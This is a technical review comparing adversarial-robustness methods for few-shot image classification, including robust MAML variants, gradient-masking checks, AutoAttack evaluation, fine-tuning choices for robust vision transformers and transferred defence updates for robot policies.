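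Which model is best depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share q of the pictures, a model's overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. R-MAML overtakes ordinary MAML when q reaches about 12%, and adversarial querying overtakes R-MAML only at about 85%. The contrastive version beats adversarial querying at every q. For an owner who fears a single well-chosen attack, such as one on a face-recognition system, only robust accuracy matters.

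R-MAML's advantage over adversarial querying comes mostly from how it weights the clean and attacked losses. Its outer loop gives the attacked loss a fifth of the weight of the clean loss, while adversarial querying ignores the clean loss. When Duan and colleagues retrained the methods and weighted R-MAML's two losses equally, R-MAML reached 37.16% clean accuracy, compared with 34.69% for adversarial querying, and the two methods' robust accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. So R-MAML mainly lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

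In the same experiments, adversarial querying scored about five points higher on clean pictures and three points higher under attack than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If retraining the same method can change the results this much, a lead of one or two points in a single paper is weak evidence that one method is better.

A larger network may reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In Duan and colleagues' tests, R-MAML with equal weights had 7.8 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary MAML with a four-layer network, but only 2.6 points lower with ResNet-12 (50.71% against 53.27%). With ResNet-12, robust accuracy rose from 3.00% to 31.14%. On 5-shot tasks, the same network reached 67.84% clean and 44.79% robust accuracy. This is the most encouraging result for robust MAML, although the attack budget was only 2/255.

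Wang and colleagues got much worse results with ResNet18. Adversarial querying reached 30.04% clean and 20.05% robust accuracy, and R-MAML reached 38.94% and 19.94%. They may have tuned this larger network badly, since ordinary MAML also did slightly worse with ResNet18 than with a four-layer network, whereas in the other paper it did eight points better with ResNet-12.

### How much longer training takes

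For MAML, the extra training time is modest. In the timings above, adversarial querying adds 24% to the time per epoch and R-MAML adds 29%. One-step attacks reduce the increase to 5%. R-MAML that fine-tunes only the head takes 36 minutes per epoch, less than ordinary MAML takes.

These increases are surprisingly small, given that ten steps of PGD require ten extra passes through the network for every query image. Ordinary MAML is already slow because it differentiates through the whole inner loop, which is probably why the attacks add relatively little time.

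Adversarial querying increases training time more for other few-shot methods. Goldblum and colleagues report that, on four graphics cards, it raised the time per epoch from 2.8 to 3.9 minutes for prototypical networks, from 4.0 to 10.9 minutes for R2-D2, and from 19.5 to 92.6 minutes for MetaOptNet. Over the 60 epochs they used, MetaOptNet's training would grow from about 20 hours to almost four days.

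The computation these methods need could become a serious obstacle for large networks. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, found it difficult to scale up meta-learning combined with PGD training. They therefore trained the feature extractor with ordinary adversarial training, which has no inner loop, and kept it frozen for new tasks.

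The trainer does all of this extra work. Someone who downloads the finished weights and fine-tunes them on clean images does no more work than with ordinary MAML.

### Why robust training might lower clean accuracy

Duan and colleagues blame the lower variety of a robust network's features, which they measure with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in feature space along which the pictures differ most. Write λ₁ for the variance along the direction with the most variation, λ₂ for the next, and so on up to the full number of features D. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d for which

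$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D} \ge 0.9.$$

If the variances were 50, 30, 15 and 5, the first two directions would cover 80% of the total and the first three 95%, so the intrinsic dimension would be three.

They computed this number for networks trained on miniImageNet with one to seven support pictures per class. For the robust networks, they also computed it for the adversarial noise, which is what the attack adds to the clean pictures.

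| Training pictures per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML, clean pictures | 80 | 103 | 139 | 151 | 157 | 160 | 179 |
| Robust MAML, clean pictures | 22 | 41 | 59 | 60 | 71 | 86 | 89 |
| Robust MAML, adversarial noise | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In every column, robust training lowers the dimension for clean pictures by at least 46%. Different tasks need different directions to separate their classes, so losing directions could make some classes hard to tell apart. The dimension for adversarial noise stays low throughout, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign that the number of training pictures should have little effect on robust accuracy.

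The proposed remedy, ITS-MAML, trains with a different number of support images than the owner will have. The table shows results for a four-layer network on miniImageNet under a ten-step PGD attack at 2/255.

| Training | 1-shot, clean | 1-shot, robust | 5-shot, clean | 5-shot, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 45.00% | 0.60% | 58.64% | 1.72% |
| R-MAML, equal weights | 37.16% | 27.87% | 55.85% | 36.30% |
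| ITS-MAML, 2 pictures per class | 41.68% | 28.12% | 53.37% | 37.38% |
| ITS-MAML, 6 pictures per class | 43.82% | 26.71% | 57.03% | 35.84% |

On 1-shot tasks, training with two pictures per class recovers more than half of the lost clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Training with six recovers most of the rest but lowers robust accuracy by about a point. On 5-shot tasks, where the owner will have more than two pictures per class, training with two lowers clean accuracy and slightly raises robust accuracy. Changing the number of training pictures is therefore another way to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and on 1-shot tasks it gives a better trade-off than R-MAML.

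ITS-MAML can also save time, because it lost almost no clean or robust accuracy when trained with fewer inner steps. The earlier robust methods lost one or the other under the same change.

The remedy has better support than the explanation. Training ordinary MAML with more pictures also raises the dimension, but it lowers clean accuracy on 1-shot tasks. Duan and colleagues answer that about 80 directions is right for one picture per class, and that a network with more will overfit. This fits their results, but they chose 80 because ordinary MAML has that dimension when it trains with one picture. A better test would change the dimension without changing the number of training pictures, and check whether clean accuracy still changed with it.

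### ADML under four tests

ADML's reported resistance can depend heavily on the test. Yin and colleagues found that FGSM lowered its accuracy by only 2.35 points on 5-shot miniImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues trained their own version and found a drop of more than 29 points under PGD. The results from Duan and colleagues fall in between.

| Tested by | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
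| Yin and colleagues | FGSM, ε = 2 | 59.38% | 57.03% |
| Duan and colleagues | FGSM, 2/255 | 56.02% | 41.96% |
| Duan and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps, 2/255 | 56.02% | 35.90% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 47.75% | 18.49% |

Yin and colleagues give no unit for ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 would be twice the entire range, so they probably mean 2 out of 255 levels. But their smaller budget, 0.2, would then be a fifth of one level, which an ordinary image file can't store. Duan and colleagues also write 2 without a unit, but they follow the set-up of Wang and colleagues, who state 2/255. Only Goldblum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues make the scale clear.

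The table suggests that the use of FGSM, which people often blame for ADML's original result, is only part of the explanation. In Duan and colleagues' tests, replacing FGSM with PGD lowers robust accuracy by six points. Their FGSM result differs from the original one by 15 points, although both tests apparently used the same budget. The original attack was probably weaker than described, as ordinary MAML's high score under it also indicated.

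In the final drop, from 35.90% to 18.49%, the budget quadrupled, the number of steps doubled and the training run changed. The choice between FGSM and PGD may also matter more at larger budgets. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, ADML kept 49.63% accuracy under FGSM but only 32.08% under PGD.

ADML keeps some robustness even under the harshest test, with 18.49% robust accuracy compared with about 6% for a random-guessing model with the same clean accuracy. It also did well on 5-shot Omniglot, where its robust accuracy was 94.19%, compared with 95.85% for adversarial querying.

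Goldblum and colleagues say that their method, adversarial querying, beats ADML on both clean and robust accuracy, which is true when they use it with R2-D2. That combination reaches 57.87% clean accuracy and 31.52% robust accuracy on the same tasks. When both methods train MAML, adversarial querying has higher robust accuracy than ADML, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower. Its overall accuracy would be higher only if an attacker altered more than about three quarters of the pictures.

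### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Testing with PGD can also overstate a model's resistance, because PGD only works if the gradient points towards a harmful change. A defence can leave adversarial examples in place but make the gradients unhelpful for finding them, which is called gradient masking.

A two-class model with a single score s(x) shows how this can happen. The model is right when s is positive, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−ks)), where k multiplies the score. The gradient with respect to the picture is

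$$\nabla_x L = -\,\frac{k\,e^{-ks}}{1+e^{-ks}}\,\nabla_x s.$$

With k = 1 and s = 1, this is about −0.27 times the gradient of the score, and FGSM works normally. With k = 1000, the factor is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero. FGSM then leaves the picture unchanged, so the model appears perfectly robust. But multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign, so both versions classify every picture the same way and have the same adversarial examples.

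*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways in which defences cause this problem:

- The model contains operations that make the gradient useless or misleading.
- The model changes its weights or the picture at random, so the gradient changes from one moment to the next.
- The model feeds its output back in as input many times, and the gradient shrinks or grows out of control along the way.

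Attacks on the test pictures of a fine-tuned MAML model should avoid the last two problems, because the weights no longer change and the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the inner loop. But a network can also learn gradients that point the wrong way, especially if its training includes only one-step attacks. ADML and the faster version of R-MAML both train on such attacks, so testers should use more than FGSM to evaluate these two methods.

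*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats an attack that does more damage with less access to the model as strong evidence of gradient masking, since an attacker with the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them. Goldblum and colleagues made this comparison for R2-D2 with adversarial querying on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. Accuracy was 59.68% against perturbations from another network and 44.80% when the attacker used the model's own gradients, so this comparison showed no sign of masking.

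They also repeated PGD from 20 random starting points, which can strengthen the attack if it sometimes gets stuck. On miniImageNet, this lowered R2-D2's robust accuracy only from 31.52% to 30.31%. On CIFAR-FS, they report 46.57%, which is higher than with one starting point. That shouldn't happen if the attacker keeps the most damaging result for each picture, so the two figures probably come from different models or test tasks.

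These checks make masking less likely for R2-D2, but they didn't include MAML. Passing them also doesn't prove that masking is absent. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a defence that passes a popular list of five checks even though its apparent resistance comes mainly from masking, as they report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Simple checks can still catch bad cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that randomly alters each picture before classifying it. A plot of the loss around a picture showed a spiky surface, where an attacker following the gradient would soon get stuck. The surface was much smoother with the randomness switched off.

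### AutoAttack and the missing retests

Different attacks can fool a model on different pictures. If two attacks each fool a model on 60 of 100 pictures, and 50 of those pictures are the same, robust accuracy measured with either attack alone is 40%. But an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70 pictures, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), uses this idea. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester can't accidentally weaken it by choosing a bad step size. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail:

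- Auto-PGD follows the gradient of the usual loss and adjusts its own step size.
- A second version of Auto-PGD divides the gap between two class scores by another gap between scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 then changes nothing, which removes the kind of masking in the example above.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and needs no gradient at all.

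Duan and colleagues provide some evidence that testing with more kinds of attack would change the results for robust MAML. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS, ADML, adversarial querying and R-MAML all had about 26% robust accuracy under PGD. Under CW, adversarial querying fell to 23.08%, while the other two stayed near 25.8%. All three scores would probably be lower if the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each picture.

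AutoAttack is still a common standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also uses it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead uses a milder test because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without special protection below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to compare. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explores other combinations of attacks.

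No one seems to have published an AutoAttack test of ADML, adversarial querying or R-MAML in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work tests other methods:

- *Generalist++* (2025) uses meta-learning to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and includes AutoAttack in its tests. But it compares itself with ordinary adversarial training, not with robust MAML.
- *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts models that match pictures with text, using 16 examples per class. Under AutoAttack it beat an earlier method on 10 of 11 datasets, by 3.29% on average. It trains prompts instead of learning starting weights with MAML.
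- Owfi and colleagues do use MAML, for radio receivers, but computed their attacks on substitute networks.

Retests matter most for methods that claim large gains without adversarial training. *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (2022) reports robust accuracy 31 to 40 points above earlier methods, including adversarial querying, on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. AutoAttack defeats most models that never trained on attacked pictures, so this result needs to be checked with an attack of that kind before anyone relies on it. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) reports resilience up to ε = 0.30. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, nearly ten times the budget in Goldblum and colleagues' tests, so the claim means little unless we know the brightness scale and the attack used.

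A retest of robust MAML needn't take much compute. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. With that many query images, each from a separate task, the standard error of robust accuracy would be at most 1.6 percentage points. That is enough to check whether a model with 45% robust accuracy under PGD really resists attack, but probably not to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

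## Which starting weights and which kind of fine-tuning keep robustness best?

Ordinary adversarial training can also produce robust starting weights, without MAML's inner loop. The developer trains a network on PGD-perturbed images from all the training classes at once, then keeps the feature extractor for users to fine-tune. Robust meta-learning is worth the extra effort only if its weights lead to better fine-tuned models than these weights do. Users can also choose whether to fine-tune the whole network or only part of it.

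### Meta-learning against ordinary adversarial training

Goldblum and colleagues compared the two kinds of starting weights. They trained each few-shot method's feature extractor on all the training classes together, with seven steps of PGD and no division into tasks, and then fine-tuned it in that method's usual way. They compared the result with a network of the same design trained by adversarial querying. These are the accuracies on 5-shot miniImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

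| Method | Robust, pre-trained | Robust, meta-learned | Clean, pre-trained | Clean, meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 18.03% | 23.07% | 32.79% | 33.45% |
| R2-D2 | 25.33% | 31.52% | 39.13% | 57.87% |
| Prototypical networks | 22.31% | 27.99% | 31.14% | 52.04% |
| MetaOptNet | 22.45% | 28.08% | 50.23% | 60.71% |

In every row, the meta-learned model is five or six points more accurate under attack. The MAML row is the best evidence about robustness, because its two models have nearly the same clean accuracy and still differ by five points under attack. For R2-D2 and prototypical networks, clean accuracy also rises by about 20 points, so much of their gain under attack may come from features that separate new classes better rather than from features that are harder to disturb.

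With 1-shot tasks and CIFAR-FS included, the meta-learned weights have higher robust accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception is prototypical networks on 1-shot miniImageNet, where the pre-trained weights score 18.06% and the meta-learned ones 17.69%. This is weak evidence for pre-training, because both scores are below chance and the meta-learned model is nearly eight points more accurate on clean pictures (33.31% against 25.58%). Replacing some of the meta-learned model's answers with a fixed label until its clean accuracy fell to 25.58% would raise its robust accuracy to about 19%, above the pre-trained model's 18.06%.

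A stronger attack widens the gap. Under PGD with 20 random restarts, the pre-trained R2-D2 model's accuracy falls from 25.33% to 19.75%, and the meta-learned model's only from 31.52% to 30.31%. Goldblum and colleagues also attacked both models on CIFAR-FS with perturbations from another network, which left the pre-trained model with 42.02% accuracy and the meta-learned one with 59.68%. That test may be a little unfair to the pre-trained model, because the other network had also gone through ordinary adversarial training, and perturbations might transfer better between models trained the same way.

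Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on 1-shot miniImageNet at 2/255. Ordinary adversarial training on the whole training set gave 28.22% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy, compared with 29.6% and 24.9% for adversarial querying and 40.9% and 22.9% for R-MAML. But their supervised baseline also did far worse than MAML on clean pictures when neither method trained on attacks. A supervised network seems to adapt badly to one picture per class, whether or not it resists attack.

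This is probably also the main reason for the results of Goldblum and colleagues. Their outer loop trained each extractor for the same fine-tuning procedure used at test time, and ordinary adversarial training didn't. In the MAML comparison, the pre-trained network may have had a further handicap, because its head was trained on the old classes and ten small gradient steps may not be enough to fit a new one. R2-D2 avoids this problem by solving for its head directly, yet meta-learning still did better there.

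### How far the small-network result reaches

The matched test used small networks and little data. miniImageNet's training set has only 38,400 images, and adversarial training usually needs much more. Goldblum and colleagues also combined common settings from earlier work instead of searching for good ones, so both the pre-trained baseline and the meta-learned models might improve with tuning.

A defence that works for large networks can fail for small ones. Layers that filter noise out of the features had helped very large ImageNet networks resist attack, but when Goldblum and colleagues added such layers to R2-D2, robust accuracy was 31.14%, compared with 31.52% without them.

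The way the head learns from the support set makes a larger difference. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet have different feature extractors, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with R2-D2's extractor design for every method. After ordinary training, R2-D2's ridge regression and MetaOptNet's support vector machine were about equally accurate on clean 5-shot miniImageNet pictures (73.02% and 73.15%). After adversarial querying, however, robust accuracy was nearly seven points higher with ridge regression (31.52%) than with the support vector machine (24.68%), and prototypical networks fell between them at 28.39%. Ridge regression also led on CIFAR-FS, though by only three or four points. The experiment doesn't show why ridge regression did better.

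### Should MAML fine-tune every layer?

Goldblum and colleagues also trained MAML with adversarial querying while updating only the head in the inner loop, as in ANIL. Wang and colleagues did the same with R-MAML, but the two experiments gave opposite results.

| Experiment | Layers fine-tuned | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, 5-shot, 8/255 | All | 33.45% | 23.07% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, 5-shot, 8/255 | Head only | 40.06% | 25.15% |
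| Wang and colleagues, 1-shot, 2/255 | All | 40.9% | 22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 1-shot, 2/255 | Head only | 37.46% | 22.7% |

The two experiments differ mostly in clean accuracy, which freezing the feature extractor raised by 6.6 points in one and lowered by 3.4 in the other. Robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points in the first and fell by 0.2 in the second, so neither experiment suggests that freezing the extractor reduces robustness.

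The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. The number of support images is an unlikely explanation, because Raghu and colleagues found that freezing the features in ordinary MAML lowered accuracy more on 5-shot tasks than on 1-shot tasks. Here, the 5-shot model did better with frozen features.

The outer-loop loss is a better candidate explanation. There, adversarial querying trains only on attacked query images. If clean fine-tuning can change the features, it may make them less robust, and the outer loop has to find weights that withstand this. Freezing the feature extractor removes that conflict. R-MAML gives the clean loss five times the weight of the attacked loss, so it has less conflict to remove and more to gain from features that adapt to the task.

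There was also more to recover at 8/255, where robust training had lowered full MAML's clean accuracy by almost 27 points. That drop suggests that the training itself went badly. Goldblum and colleagues trained with ten inner steps, while Wang and colleagues used five, and each step adds another matrix to the meta-gradient when the inner loop updates every layer. A simpler inner loop may just have been easier to train.

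I think variation between training runs may also have contributed to the 3.4-point loss. That loss is larger than I would expect, since ordinary MAML lost only 0.2 points on 1-shot tasks when Raghu and colleagues restricted the inner loop to the head. Different groups have reported results up to five points apart for the same robust method on the same task. Finding the cause would take several runs of each version, with only one setting changed at a time.

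Goldblum and colleagues explain their result by citing *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019). They report that it found a network's robustness depends on its early layers. Retraining those layers on a new task greatly reduced robust accuracy, while retraining only the later ones largely preserved it. In MAML the early layers hardly change in ten small steps, so the risk of losing robustness should be greater for owners who fine-tune for much longer.

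### Long fine-tuning on clean pictures

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) took vision transformers with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on full datasets in six ways. These ranged from updating every weight to linear probing, which trains only a new head. Other methods, such as adapters (small extra modules inside each layer) and visual prompts (extra learned inputs to each layer), left nearly all the original weights unchanged.

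After clean fine-tuning on Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, linear probing had robust accuracy at least 20 percentage points higher than any other method, with similar clean accuracy. Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned on attacked pictures. For the Swin transformer, they calculated that this step contributed 99% of the final robustness when every layer was fine-tuned, 78% with visual prompts and 13% with linear probing. Based on these shares and the final scores, robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning would be about 0.5%, 12% and 47%, respectively.

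So clean fine-tuning of every layer destroyed nearly all the robustness inherited from the starting weights here. With robust MAML, by contrast, Goldblum and colleagues gained only 0.22 points by replacing clean fine-tuning with adversarial fine-tuning. The obvious difference is the length of fine-tuning. A few small steps barely change the features, linear probing doesn't change them at all, and many passes through a dataset can replace them.

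Freezing weights only makes sense if the features are already robust. When Hua and colleagues started from ordinary ImageNet weights, even adversarial linear probing reached less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR10 and Caltech256. No method that leaves most weights unchanged exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256. Updating every layer worked best from these weights, since it can replace the fragile features. CLIP, which was trained on far more images, was no better as a starting point than ordinary ImageNet weights.

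### When frozen features don't fit the task

A robust feature is useful only if it helps distinguish the new classes. The table gives the Swin transformer's robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, measured under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. CUB200 contains images of bird species, and Stanford Dogs contains images of dog breeds.

| What the owner fine-tunes | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
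|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, random head | 59.12% | 35.62% | 49.13% | 31.55% | 24.79% |
| Head only | 37.30% | 25.46% | 54.47% | 24.56% | 45.45% |
| Head first, then all layers | 60.85% | 37.38% | 55.42% | 32.03% | 45.57% |

Training only the head is better on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs and worse on the other three. Hua and colleagues found that an owner can largely predict this from clean accuracy. They measured how much better or worse linear probing does than full fine-tuning, relative to full fine-tuning:

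$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{head}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{full}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{full}}}.$$

Across 51 models, the gap between frozen and retrained features in clean accuracy after clean fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.896 with the same gap in robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. If frozen features do nearly as well as retrained ones on clean images, freezing them is likely to help under attack. However, the models cover only five datasets, and differences between the datasets may account for most of the correlation, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 51 independent cases.

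The pictures in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained network had probably seen the same breeds, and perhaps some of the same photographs. The result on that dataset therefore shows how well the network keeps its robustness on familiar classes, whereas few-shot learning is meant for new ones.

### Starting with a trained head

The last row of the table above shows robust linear initialisation, the method Hua and colleagues propose. The owner first trains only the head on attacked pictures, then fine-tunes the whole network on them, starting from that trained head.

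The reason for doing it in this order is that a random head damages good features. Let W hold the head's weights, p the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and y a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is

$$W^\top (p - y).$$

With a random W, the first updates move the features in arbitrary directions, and these updates are large because p is mostly wrong. With five classes, a head that gives each class a probability of 0.2 has an error p − y of length 0.89. A trained head that gives the right class 0.9 and each of the others 0.025 has an error of length 0.11, about an eighth as long. Fine-tuning from the trained head therefore starts with smaller updates in a more useful direction.

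MAML can't avoid the problem in this way, because the order of the classes is arbitrary and no initial head can be right for every task. But its outer loop trains the features on this kind of fine-tuning, so it can learn features that the fine-tuning damages little.

Robust linear initialisation raised the fully fine-tuned model's average accuracy over the five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01% on clean pictures and from 40.04% to 46.25% under attack. Over four fine-tuning methods, the average gains were 3.88 points on clean pictures and 2.44 points under attack. Under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, the average gain was 3.53 points.

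Most of the gain under attack comes from Stanford Dogs, where full fine-tuning improved by 20.78 points. But training the head alone (linear probing) had already reached 45.45% there, and the second stage added only 0.12 points. AutoAttack scores were identical before and after the second stage. Hua and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images, so they may have selected one from early in the second stage, when the model was still essentially the linear probe. On CUB200, the better head lowered robust accuracy for all three methods that update only a small part of the network.

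Starting from a head trained on clean images can also improve robustness. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning reached 52.85% robust accuracy with a clean head, compared with 49.13% with a random head and 55.42% with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR10, a clean head was hardly better than a random one.

Inherited robustness also depends on the attack budget used in training. Pre-training used 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget but only 30.9% at 8/255. A model with adapters and a random head did worse at 4/255 (68.5%) but better at 8/255 (36.3%), presumably because it learned more of its robustness during fine-tuning, which used attacks at 8/255.

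### Changing a little of every layer

The best compromise in later experiments lies between freezing the extractor and retraining it. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned an adversarially pre-trained Swin transformer on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Flowers102. They generated the training attacks with either seven steps of PGD or one step of FGSM. The table shows their results against ten-step PGD at 8/255, averaged over the five datasets.

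| What the owner fine-tunes | Clean, after PGD training | Robust, after PGD training | Robust, after FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 77.1% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Head only | 81.6% | 37.8% | 36.4% |
| Biases and head | 83.2% | 46.5% | 45.1% |
| Adapters and head | 83.7% | 48.0% | 46.3% |

Biases are the constants that each layer adds to its outputs, and they make up a tiny part of the network. Changing only these or the adapters gives better clean and robust accuracy than either extreme. This fits the earlier explanation, because the features can adjust to the new classes without moving far from the robust ones. On a second transformer, ViT-B, adapters again had the best average, but changing the biases was no better under attack than full fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 pictures each from the dogs and flowers, and small changes again beat both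 extremes.

Results on Stanford Dogs at 4/255 also support a cautious view of robust linear initialisation. Training the head alone gave 68.96% robust accuracy, and then training every layer lowered it to 64.64%. This two-stage training was still far better than full fine-tuning from a random head, which gave 39.28%.

A network trained from scratch on FGSM attacks can suddenly lose all resistance to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi saw this happen to a ResNet-50 at a perturbation size of 8/255. When training started from robust pre-trained weights, it didn't happen at 4/255 or 8/255 with any of the four kinds of fine-tuning. When only the head was trained, it didn't happen even at 32/255. They suggest that this failure is less likely when fewer weights can change.

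The type of attack used in fine-tuning affects training time more than the number of layers updated. On Caltech256, adversarial fine-tuning with PGD took 13.5 hours when updating all layers and 12 hours when updating only the head, because generating each attack still requires passes through the whole network. FGSM took about a quarter of the time and reduced robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points at 8/255, or 0.39 points at 4/255.

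### Do larger networks change the comparison?

Swin-B and ViT-B have well over a thousand times as many weights as the four-layer network in the original MAML experiments, and were pre-trained on over a million images. Their best results on photographs are far better than those of robust MAML. Zhao and Bagchi reached 57.78% robust accuracy with adapters on Caltech256 at 8/255, where guessing would score less than 1%. Robust MAML reached 23.07% on 5-shot miniImageNet at the same budget, with only five classes to choose from.

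Most of these owners had thousands of labelled pictures, so the comparison is very uneven. Flowers102 comes closest to few-shot learning, because its standard training set has only ten pictures of each flower. If Zhao and Bagchi used that set, about 50% robust accuracy on 102 classes is remarkable for so little data. But they had to attack those pictures during fine-tuning, and robust MAML is meant to spare the owner that work.

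Someone who works with ordinary photographs and can run a large network should therefore probably start with one that was adversarially pre-trained on a large dataset. This doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training is the better method, because meta-learning did better in almost every comparison with equal networks and equal data, and neither study on transformers included a meta-learned network of similar size. Someone could also combine the two methods by running adversarial querying on the adapters or head of the pre-trained transformer.

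### Copying the structure of a robust network

Both approaches so far require the owner to begin from the robust network itself. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, instead use a robust network as a teacher for another one, which may have a different design and different classes. The student trains on its own clean pictures, and the teacher processes the same pictures. Write U and V for one layer's features in the teacher and the student, with a row for each picture and the average row subtracted. Their similarity is

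$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (Pogoncheff and Beyeler print the two norms below the line squared, which looks like a slip, since a layer would then not usually score 1 against itself.) CKA is close to 1 when pictures that are alike to the teacher are also alike to the student. The student then minimises

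$$\mu L_{\text{task}} + (1-\mu)(1 - \text{CKA}),$$

with μ setting how much the original task counts. The student doesn't have to copy any single feature, only which pictures lie near each other.

The teachers in the main experiments were robust to 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur. With CIFAR-10 teachers and CIFAR-100 students, the method raised the students' average accuracy on clean and corrupted images by 4.5 points, about a third of the gain from training students directly on corrupted images. The next best method, which achieved about a sixth of that gain, limits how far the final features can drift during fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues had used this approach to preserve adversarial robustness.

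Linear probing reached only 11% to 24% accuracy in the same test, because features that separate ten classes weren't enough for a hundred. Hua and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness on CIFAR10, and copying the structure could help most with it. But Pogoncheff and Beyeler didn't test adversarial examples. Noise and blur aren't chosen to fool a particular network, so a student that stays accurate on them could still fail under PGD.

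### Adding a defence to a finished model

Robustness can also be added to a model after fine-tuning. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies, which are networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The attacker places an adversarial patch in the camera's view. This pattern covers part of the picture, and its changes to that part don't have to be small.

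For a policy with image-encoder weights θ, adversarial fine-tuning on its own task produces robust weights θᴿ. The difference is the defence update

$$\Delta = \theta^R - \theta.$$

Without further training, Zhang, Yang and colleagues added this update to the encoder of another policy, which other people could have fine-tuned for a different task. They took updates from two groups of simulated tasks and tested them on two other groups, called Goal and Long. These are the success rates with patches in both of the robot's camera views.

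| Defence | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Update from one other group | 93.0% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of two updates | 94.6% | 76.6% | 90.4% | 62.0% |
| Average, rescaled | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on the task itself | 96.4% | 96.2% | 92.6% | 85.2% |

A single borrowed update gives most of the protection. The plain average of two protects less well because the updates point in nearly unrelated directions, which makes their average about a quarter shorter than the originals. Scaling it up by a factor of 1.35, to match their mean length, restores the protection. Doubling it instead lowers success under attack to 74.2% and 54.4%.

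The attacker had made these patches for the undefended policies. When the attacker made new patches for the defended ones, the success rate with the rescaled average fell to 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long. These rates were still far above those of the undefended policies, and close to the 85.4% and 43.8% achieved by policies with their own adversarial fine-tuning. On a real robot arm with printed patches, the borrowed defence raised average success over four tasks from 20.3% to 45.8%. Without an attack, the undefended policies averaged 68.0%.

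The receiving policy gains only the resistance that the update contains. In another policy network, an update trained against one type of patch raised success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under that attack, but only to 2.0% under a patch that diverts the network's attention. Updates from a broader defence gave success rates of about 72% under both attacks.

The method also requires the policies to share an architecture and starting weights, since otherwise the numbers in Δ wouldn't correspond to the right weights in the other network. Models fine-tuned from one MAML initialisation meet this condition unusually well, because they are only a few steps apart. A defence update from one of them might protect the others too, and it would be nearly the same as repairing the shared starting weights directly. The robot policies had far more training on each task than a MAML model gets, so this would need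 a separate test on MAML models.
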